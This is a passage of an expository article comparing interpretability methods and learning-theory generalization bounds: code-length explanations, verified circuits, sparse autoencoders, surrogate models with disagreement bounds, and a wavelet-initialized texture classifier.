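| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE output carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78%. The resulting drop in surprise barely offsets the 15 bits that this step adds to the explanation. The last step adds seven bits and removes all the remaining surprise. The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, which makes the output always TRUE.

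ARC's 23 bits include an account of how these particular gates produce the output. A code for functions could describe the function itself, "always TRUE", in a few bits, and that length would be enough for an Occam bound. Because ARC's total also depends on the gates, two circuits that compute the same function can have explanations of very different lengths.

In the example, researchers must first know that the circuit always outputs TRUE. When a reader raised this problem, ARC suggested starting with a claim supported by random samples, such as "the model does this less than once in a million cases". Researchers would then look for the explanation with the lowest total surprise and use it to estimate the model's behavior on other inputs. This would be an inference from a sample to a population, as in learning theory, but ARC offers no theorem bounding how often the inference would be wrong.

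### Code length for features

Other researchers use code length to choose among descriptions of a network's internal activity. Many of these descriptions come from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reproduce a layer's activity from a few active units in a much larger set. Researchers treat each unit as a feature and label it based on the texts that activate it.

If a layer's activity consists of 768 numbers stored at eight bits each, it takes 6,144 bits to record. Suppose an autoencoder with 16,384 features uses 20 of them to describe that activity. Naming each active feature takes 14 bits and recording its strength takes eight, so the 20 features take 440 bits. A complete message also has to include the remaining error and, once for the whole data set, the autoencoder itself.

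A score that only rewarded having few active features would allow an autoencoder to have a separate feature for every pattern of activity in the data, so that only one ever had to be active at a time. Counting the autoencoder in the code length prevents this, because its list of features would be as long as the data. Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed this view of sparse autoencoders as compression in 2024. In 2025 Braun and colleagues applied a similar idea to a network's weights, using a form of parameter decomposition that splits them into components with short descriptions.

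Gross also hopes to turn feature descriptions into proofs. In the interview, he describes a project with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activity of all layers at once. The proof would list the features active on each input, calculate the accuracy they imply, and bound the difference from the real network. This saves work only if one can run each feature through the network separately and combine the results. Presenting a list of features as a complete explanation therefore assumes that the features hardly interact, and the proof would measure how closely this holds.

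### Separating structure from interpretation

A short description of a network's parts may still be hard to understand. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give this difficulty its own term. They represent a network as a diagram of connected components and define

compositional description length = cost of the wiring + cost of the components + cost of interpreting the components

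The first two terms form the structural cost, which depends only on the network and the chosen code. The third is the cost of relating the components to concepts that a particular person understands. An explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, within a set tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum of these terms is at least the length of the shortest possible description of the explanation, so reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on that length.

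Suppose a single component of a network identifies both an animal and its color. Specifying the component takes 1,000 bits and interpreting it takes 300. An equivalent network has a separate component for each task. The two components take 600 bits, the wiring takes 50 and interpretation takes 100, so the total falls from 1,300 to 750. A third version might need only 500 bits for its components and wiring, but use components so unfamiliar that interpreting them takes 900, for a total of 1,400. Gauderis and colleagues' general rule, the parsimony criterion, is that restructuring a network improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits of structure as it adds in interpretation.

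This states the problem clearly, but nobody has a good way to measure the last term. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code in which a structure with a shorter description is never harder to interpret. They prove that any compression in such a code improves the explanation, which follows almost immediately from the definition. The hard part is finding such a code, since the trials with Prolog programs showed that ordinary measures of length don't have this property. They hope that networks rely on regularities that people also recognize, though their theorems don't assume it. They leave automatic methods for finding better structures to future work.

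### Guarantees for circuits

A proof can also establish that a small circuit behaves like the whole network. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activity of the other components and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a continuous region around each chosen input. The method joins the network to a copy of the circuit and uses verification software to prove that their outputs differ by at most a set amount throughout the region. A second guarantee covers every value the other components could take for inputs in such a region, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of fixed values.

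They also distinguish four meanings of a "minimal" circuit:

- **Quasi-minimal:** there is at least one component whose removal makes the circuit fail.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component makes it fail.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components makes it fail.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no circuit with fewer components works.

The difference matters even in a tiny example. Suppose a network has six components, each of which computes 0 or 1 from the inputs x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The first component computes x₂, and the second and third both compute x₁. A circuit of these three components outputs x₂, as the whole network does. Removing any one of them changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves only the first component, which still outputs x₂.

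Stronger forms of minimality take longer to establish. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten checks, while finding a locally minimal one may take on the order of a million. Each check can be slow because it may require a separate proof.

In experiments on standard image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input. Their own circuits came with guarantees against such changes, but only near the chosen images, so the guarantees don't limit the error rate on new photographs. Different mechanisms can also match the same network perfectly. In the example, the second component computes x₁ and the fourth computes whether exactly one of the inputs is 1. Together they give x₂ on every input, yet they share no component with the circuit that uses x₂ alone.

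### Stand-ins for language models

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies similar verification to language models. It measures how well sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate the neurons of a layer, match the models they describe when someone rewords the input. The paper doesn't prove that interpretation is impossible, despite its title.

In the paper, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after changing a sentence's wording. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the sparse autoencoder kept only eight or nine of the 20 features when one word was replaced with a synonym, while the transcoder kept 16 or 17. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the autoencoder kept about two.

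They also calculated certified limits on how much each stand-in could differ from the original layer, over a region that includes all combinations of synonyms. For GPT-2, both the certified limit and the largest difference they could find were greater in later layers, so the verification method alone doesn't explain the poor results there. Training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the limit by about 90% in one layer. Even so, they could certify only two or three of its top 20 features as surviving a change of wording.

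Some of this instability comes from the language model itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases, and in those cases a faithful description of the model should change too. Current verifiers also can't handle a complete language model, so Ladner and Althoff used examples to estimate the possible inputs to each layer separately. Their guarantees therefore cover single layers and don't establish that a set of features describes the whole model.

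## What a single representation would have to satisfy

A list of five rules can be both an explanation and the basis of a bound, but the models that most need explaining are networks. The list is still useful if it closely imitates a network. Let f be the network and g the readable description. Whenever f gives a wrong answer, either g gives the same wrong answer or f and g disagree. So, as with a shallow tree that imitates a network,

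risk of f ≤ risk of g + rate at which f and g disagree

This holds for any two classifiers, however large, and for any number of categories. If g has a short code, the Occam bound limits the first term, and fresh unlabelled inputs are enough to measure the second. The description g would then be a shared representation, because people would read it and the bound would depend on its complexity.

### A certificate for the network

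Suppose g is a list of five rules that takes 44 bits and gets 8% of 10,000 training examples wrong. On 20,000 fresh inputs, f and g disagree 3% of the time. For 95% confidence overall, each of the two estimates may fail with probability 2.5%, and ln(1/0.025) is 3.69. Then

risk of g ≤ 0.08 + √( (44 × 0.693 + 3.69) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.121

disagreement ≤ 0.03 + √( 3.69 / 40,000 ) ≈ 0.040

and the certified error of f is about 16.1%. The size of f appears nowhere, and f may have trained on the same 10,000 labels. But g has to be final before anyone compares it with f on the fresh inputs. If a researcher uses those inputs to find the list that best imitates f, the 44 bits enter the second calculation too, and the total rises to 18.1%.

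More data would not bring the bound below 11%, the sum of the two measured rates. If those rates are exact, the true risk of f lies between 5% and 11%. It is 5% if f is right on every input where f and g differ, but the bound is still 11%, because the inequality counts every disagreement as a possible error by f. The bound for f is therefore never lower than the bound for g, so it can't show that the network is better than its description. Someone who only wants a certified classifier could use the rule list and discard the network, as Rudin would recommend.

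If f gets 6% of 2,000 labelled examples wrong in a held-out test, its certified error is 8.7%, much lower than the readable route's 16.1%. But the readable route leaves every label available for training. It also gives people a rule that matches the network's answer at least 96% of the time, along with 600 inputs on which they can study the exceptions.

The readable route also helps explain why the network succeeds, which a held-out score can't do. When such a short list has low training error, that is good evidence of a real pattern, and f agrees with the list on nearly all inputs.

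Next year, the school could measure the disagreement again on new students before they sit the exam. If it has risen from 3% to 12%, the list no longer describes the network well. If it hasn't, the list still describes the network well, but the bound on the list's risk may not hold for the new students.

### The conditions

The code length counts only if researchers fix the language before they see the training data. Suppose they instead train a network, find that it relies on an odd combination of attendance and quiz scores, and name this combination "engagement". The rule "pass if engagement is high" is short, and teachers can learn to apply it. It may also match the network's outputs and internal steps exactly. But its code length leaves out the bits needed to define "engagement".

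Researchers can choose their vocabulary after looking at the data if they count the bits needed to specify that choice. If they picked the 200 conditions available to the rule list from ten million candidates this way, each condition it uses takes 23.3 bits instead of 7.6. The list then takes 122 bits, and its added term rises from 4.1 to 6.6 points. The same problem affects rules about features that a sparse autoencoder learned from the training data, but training the autoencoder on other data avoids it.

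Ordinary text can also serve as the fixed language. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) treats written prompts as the hypotheses. The prompts describe each category to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A prompt gets a shorter code if a language model assigns it a higher probability. Suppose there are ten categories, each described by a five-token prompt. If all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, the prompts take about 780 bits and add 16 percentage points to the bound with 10,000 examples. If the language model encodes them at four bits per token, they take 200 bits and add 8 points.

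With only 100 examples, those 200 bits would add 84 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) looks for more informative priors for such small samples. But a prompt like "a photo of a cat" is easy to read and doesn't reveal how CLIP recognizes cats, so it describes only what someone added to an existing model.

A description also has to be short. A network might predict a student's result by finding the most similar of 10,000 past students and copying that student's result. Teachers would understand that sentence at once, and it correctly describes both the outputs and the steps. But the function also depends on the 10,000 records, which take two million bits to write down if each contains 200 yes-or-no conditions.

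Comparing new students with only 20 typical past students would add much less to the bound. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a theorem for rules that depend on a small part of the training set. The added term accounts for which 20 records were chosen but not for their contents, provided that the training error is measured on the other 9,980. At 95% confidence, it is about 8.9 points. An explanation by typical cases can therefore support a bound if it uses few enough of them.

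The description must also rarely disagree with the network's predictions, and having similar internal steps doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network computes a weighted average of homework marks and predicts a pass above 50. A readable version rounds the weights, which changes the average by at most half a mark. If a quarter of the students have averages within half a mark of 50, the rounding could change many of their predictions. The disagreement term might still be 10%, even though the description has the right steps and nearly the right internal values.

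Comprehensibility has to be tested separately from brevity and accuracy. A compressed network can take only a couple of thousand bits in a code fixed beforehand, and it is an exact description of its own outputs and internal steps, but nobody can read it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes brevity as a common substitute for studies with people.

The same inequality applies to a trial with people. Suppose 400 people study the five rules, each applies them to one new case, and 5% get a different answer from g. At 95% confidence, the rate of such errors is at most 11.1%. Since g and f disagree at most 4.0% of the time, people who have studied the rules should predict the network's answer at least 85% of the time. A researcher can't make this claim from the 44 bits alone.

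An explanation that is supposed to describe a mechanism must also get the steps right. Suppose a network multiplies two digits by looking up one of 100 stored products, and someone explains that it uses repeated addition. The explanation is short, clear and right about every output, but it describes the wrong steps. Disabling the part that stores 7 × 8 would spoil only that product, whereas damaging a mechanism for repeated addition would spoil many.

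Gauderis and colleagues call a match between outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values in the explanation to stay close to the network's own. They suggest measuring this match on deliberately altered internal states as well as on ordinary inputs. The disagreement bound does not require explanatory faithfulness, because it depends only on outputs.

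### Surrogates that carry a guarantee

Bazinet and colleagues applied the disagreement inequality to two real networks, one trained on MNIST digits and the other on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained simpler or more restricted networks as surrogates. After setting aside validation data, they reserved a fifth of the rest to measure disagreement, ignoring its labels. They used the exact binomial distribution instead of Hoeffding's inequality because it gives the smallest valid limit for a count of disagreements. In the school example, using the binomial distribution would reduce the limit on disagreement from 4.0% to about 3.2%.

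The table shows the certified error of the original network at 99% confidence. Its test error was 0.5% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Network determined by selected training examples (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Network with random weights and a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |

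These are large improvements over the other bounds Bazinet and colleagues could compute for the unmodified networks. A bound based on dividing up the input space gave 86.6% and 90.6%, and one based on the size of the weights gave more than 300 million percent for MNIST.

The best results come from the least ambitious choice of surrogate, a network trained on a random part of the data. It can be tested on the rest, so its bound needs no complexity term. This is useful in practice because the original network can still train on the labels used in that test. But the guarantee comes from the test rather than from a short description.

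The compressed surrogates take up only about 0.03 to 0.04 kilobytes, or a few hundred bits, but this excludes the starting network, which had already trained on 20% of the MNIST training data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 data. On CIFAR-10, further training improved that network only slightly, if at all.

In the CIFAR-10 result, the original model was more accurate than its compressed surrogate but had a higher certified error. The surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and a certified error of 20.2%. The original had a test error of 5.8%, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 9% of images. The inequality treats each disagreement as an error by the original, which raises the original's certified error to 35.1%.

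Bazinet and colleagues used unlabelled reviews to train the surrogates to copy two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The code length then enters both terms. Using a loss that can't exceed 0.18, they certified that the loss was at most 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while the measured losses were 0.012 and 0.010. They also compared the models with versions stored at four bits per weight and certified that the errors differed by at most about 2%. This could reassure a company that wants to replace a model with a cheaper copy.

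All these surrogates are neural networks, so none of them explains anything to a person. The theorem would work equally well with a decision tree as the surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues list trees among the methods with suitable guarantees but did not try one. They acknowledge that a good surrogate for a very complex model can be hard to find. A readable surrogate for photographs would be even harder to find.

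Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, come closer to the methods of interpretability. They replace the activity of one layer in a language model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it and leave the later layers unchanged. Their bound on the original model's loss adds three quantities and a statistical margin:

- the loss of the altered model;
- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes;
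- a penalty for new text that needs features outside a pool chosen on separate data.

The bounds were better than random guessing for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify, partly because errors introduced there grew less on the way to the output. GPT-2 Small showed little of this pattern.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that testing the original model directly gives a tighter bound. At 95% confidence, the statistical margin alone is about 3.6 times as wide with their method. They use their method to check whether the autoencoder preserves enough of the model's behavior, which a direct test can't show. They don't examine whether people understand the features. The object they certify also includes all the model's other layers, so it is far from a short description.

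### A texture classifier that begins as an algorithm

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) begin with an algorithm people already understand, write it as a network, and let training change it only as much as necessary. This avoids searching for a description after training.

The task is to recognize textures, which are images with repeated local structure, such as brick or grass. The algorithm, the scattering transform, uses wavelets, which are short ripples with a particular width and direction. It compares each part of the image with each ripple and keeps only the strength of the match. It then applies wider ripples to these strengths and averages the results over the image. On a brick wall, for example, one ripple might respond to the horizontal joints and a wider one to the spacing between them.

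The method assumes that a texture comes from a random process with the same statistics everywhere in the image. Averaging over one large image then gives nearly the same values as averaging over many images from the same process. If different classes have different statistics, a simple classifier can separate them.

Zhang and colleagues set the starting weights so that the network computes exactly this transform. They first train only the final linear classifier, then the whole network, with a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the starting weights. They distinguish their goal from work in which only the architecture follows an algorithm, where ordinary training can move the weights so far that they no longer have a clear meaning.

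Because the starting weights don't depend on the training data, they can also be the center of a PAC-Bayes prior. The posterior has the same spread around the trained weights, so the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the two centers. For all networks within a distance R of the start, the bound is

risk ≤ share of training examples with a margin of at most γ + 4 √( (R² h ln(4dh) / τ² + ln(6M/δ)) / (M − 1) )

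Here M is the number of training examples, d the number of weight matrices and h their largest dimension. The margin is again the correct class's score minus the next highest score. Shifting the weights by τ must change each output by less than γ/4. Zhang and colleagues prove that the scattering network has this kind of stability.

Halving R roughly halves the added term, or gives the same guarantee with a quarter of the examples. But the added term can still be very large. If h is 100, d is 20, τ is 0.1 and R is 1, then with 10,000 examples it is about 12, or 1,200 percentage points.

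Zhang and colleagues call the bound "an a priori design principle" and don't calculate it for their trained networks. They reject its use as a numerical certificate because one can measure the finished network directly on held-out data. They use the theorem as a reason to keep the network close to the algorithm, and they test experimentally whether doing so helps.

They used four datasets, each at several training sizes: DTD (47 kinds of texture), EuroSAT (satellite images), MinC-2500 (materials in everyday scenes), and SuroTex (a large collection of textures). They compared the fine-tuned network with the unchanged algorithm, the same network started from random weights, and ScatNet B.A., an earlier design that keeps the wavelets fixed and learns how to combine their outputs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, without a penalty on distance.

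| Training data | Unchanged algorithm | Random start | ScatNet B.A. | Fine-tuned algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 6 images per class | 17.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 19.3 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 43.3 |
| EuroSAT, 8–9 per class | 27.8 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 64.8 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| MinC-2500, 4 per class | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| MinC-2500, all | 40.6 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 57.2 |
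| SuroTex, 1 per class | 34.7 | 49.0 | 55.8 | 60.1 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 98.9 |

Starting from the algorithm clearly helped when data were scarce. With more data, ScatNet B.A. was far better on MinC-2500, whose images look least like pure textures.

The evidence for the penalty is weaker. Across the fine-tuned networks, those that moved less tended to have smaller generalization gaps, as the theorem suggests. On the full MinC-2500 set, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the gap from 20.2 to 3.0 points, but test accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 50.0%. The gap narrowed mostly because the network fit the training data less well. With the smallest training sets, where a guarantee would be most useful, the penalty did not narrow the gap on EuroSAT or SuroTex.

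The choice of starting point still matters. When Zhang and colleagues penalized the randomly started network's distance from zero, also with λ = 1, its accuracy on the full DTD set fell to 2.5%, close to guessing. The fine-tuned algorithm reached 40.8% with the same penalty strength.

They also checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets. A wavelet's positive and negative parts must cancel. The randomly started network's filters failed this test, while the typical fine-tuned filter came close to passing. Fine-tuned filters were also closer to the original family of wavelets than randomly started filters that had moved equally far. The worst filters deteriorated as the training set grew, though less with the penalty. With λ = 1, the filters' directions and widths barely changed. So the penalty preserved the interpretation best, but on the full datasets the most accurate fine-tuned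 networks were trained without it.

These checks cover the parts of the network better than the whole. With four directions and six layers, the transform can produce up to 5⁶, or 15,625, measurements for each color channel, and the classifier forms weighted sums of them. Someone who understands every wavelet might still be unable to predict a classification, and the study did not test this with people. The unchanged algorithm also approximates the trained network poorly on MinC-2500. Their accuracies differ by 16.6 points, so they disagree on at least 16.6% of the test images.

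### How the candidates compare

The table applies the conditions to the main candidates. It omits the local learning coefficient, which is a number rather than a description of a function.

| Candidate | Language fixed before the data | Few bits | Low disagreement with the network | Tested with people | Matches internal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule list imitating a network | Yes | Yes | Varies; often high for images and text | In a few trials | No |
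| Compressed network | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a description of itself | No | Yes, but unreadable |
| RASP program | Mostly | Yes | Rarely measured | No | Not established |
| Fourier circuit for addition | No, found after training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compact proof | Not needed, as it uses no sample | Measures proof length instead | Accounted for in the proof | No | Partly |
| Text prompt for CLIP | Yes, if CLIP and the prior came first | Yes | Not applicable | No | No |
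| Network surrogates (Bazinet and colleagues) | Yes | Only the compressed ones | Measured; high for some on CIFAR-10 | No | Not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder in a language model (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | Yes | No | Measured as a change in loss | No | At one layer |
| Texture network (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | No | At least 4–17% from the unchanged algorithm | No | Filters mostly do |

A rule list comes closest to meeting the requirements for data such as school records, as long as nobody claims it describes the network's mechanism. The Fourier circuit does well on every requirement except the language and tests with people. The texture network has the most natural fixed language, because its designers chose wavelets based on what they know about images, but it has neither a short code nor a useful numerical bound.

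### The case for two separate tools

Getting both an error guarantee and an explanation doesn't require a shared representation. In the school example, a test on 2,000 labelled examples certifies that the network's error is at most 8.7%, and the comparison on unlabelled inputs shows that the rule list nearly always gives the same answer as the network. Together they give a tighter guarantee than the combined bound's 16.1%, with the same explanation. The combined bound is useful only if the school can't set aside 2,000 labelled examples for testing or wants to know why the network generalizes.

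Each tool can also develop more freely alone. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use verification software to calculate an upper limit on how much the trained network could change if someone replaced training examples, and from this derive a bound on the generalization gap, averaged over possible training samples. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other computed bounds with a full proof, on problems that included training a classifier on top of a large language model. The method requires no description of what the network has learned. Interpretability researchers could recognize waves in an addition network because they did not have to choose a vocabulary in advance.

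Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish guarantees from explanations even within learning theory. A simple function class is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds under every distribution. But an algorithm with a complex class can still do well on distributions that suit it. A description of the learned function alone cannot explain why those distributions suit the algorithm.

Separating the guarantee from the explanation causes problems when they concern different functions. If a company publishes its network's test error but explains the network's decisions with a rule list, the list misleads customers wherever it disagrees with the network, which was Rudin's objection to surrogates. The company can easily check how often the two disagree by running both on unlabelled inputs.

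Two tools and a measured disagreement rate are currently the better choice for anyone with enough labels for a test. A shared representation is worth trying where labels are expensive and a short rule already closely matches the network, which is most likely in tables whose columns have clear meanings. For photographs and ordinary text, nobody has yet found a description that people can follow, is short enough for a useful bound, and closely matches a good network.
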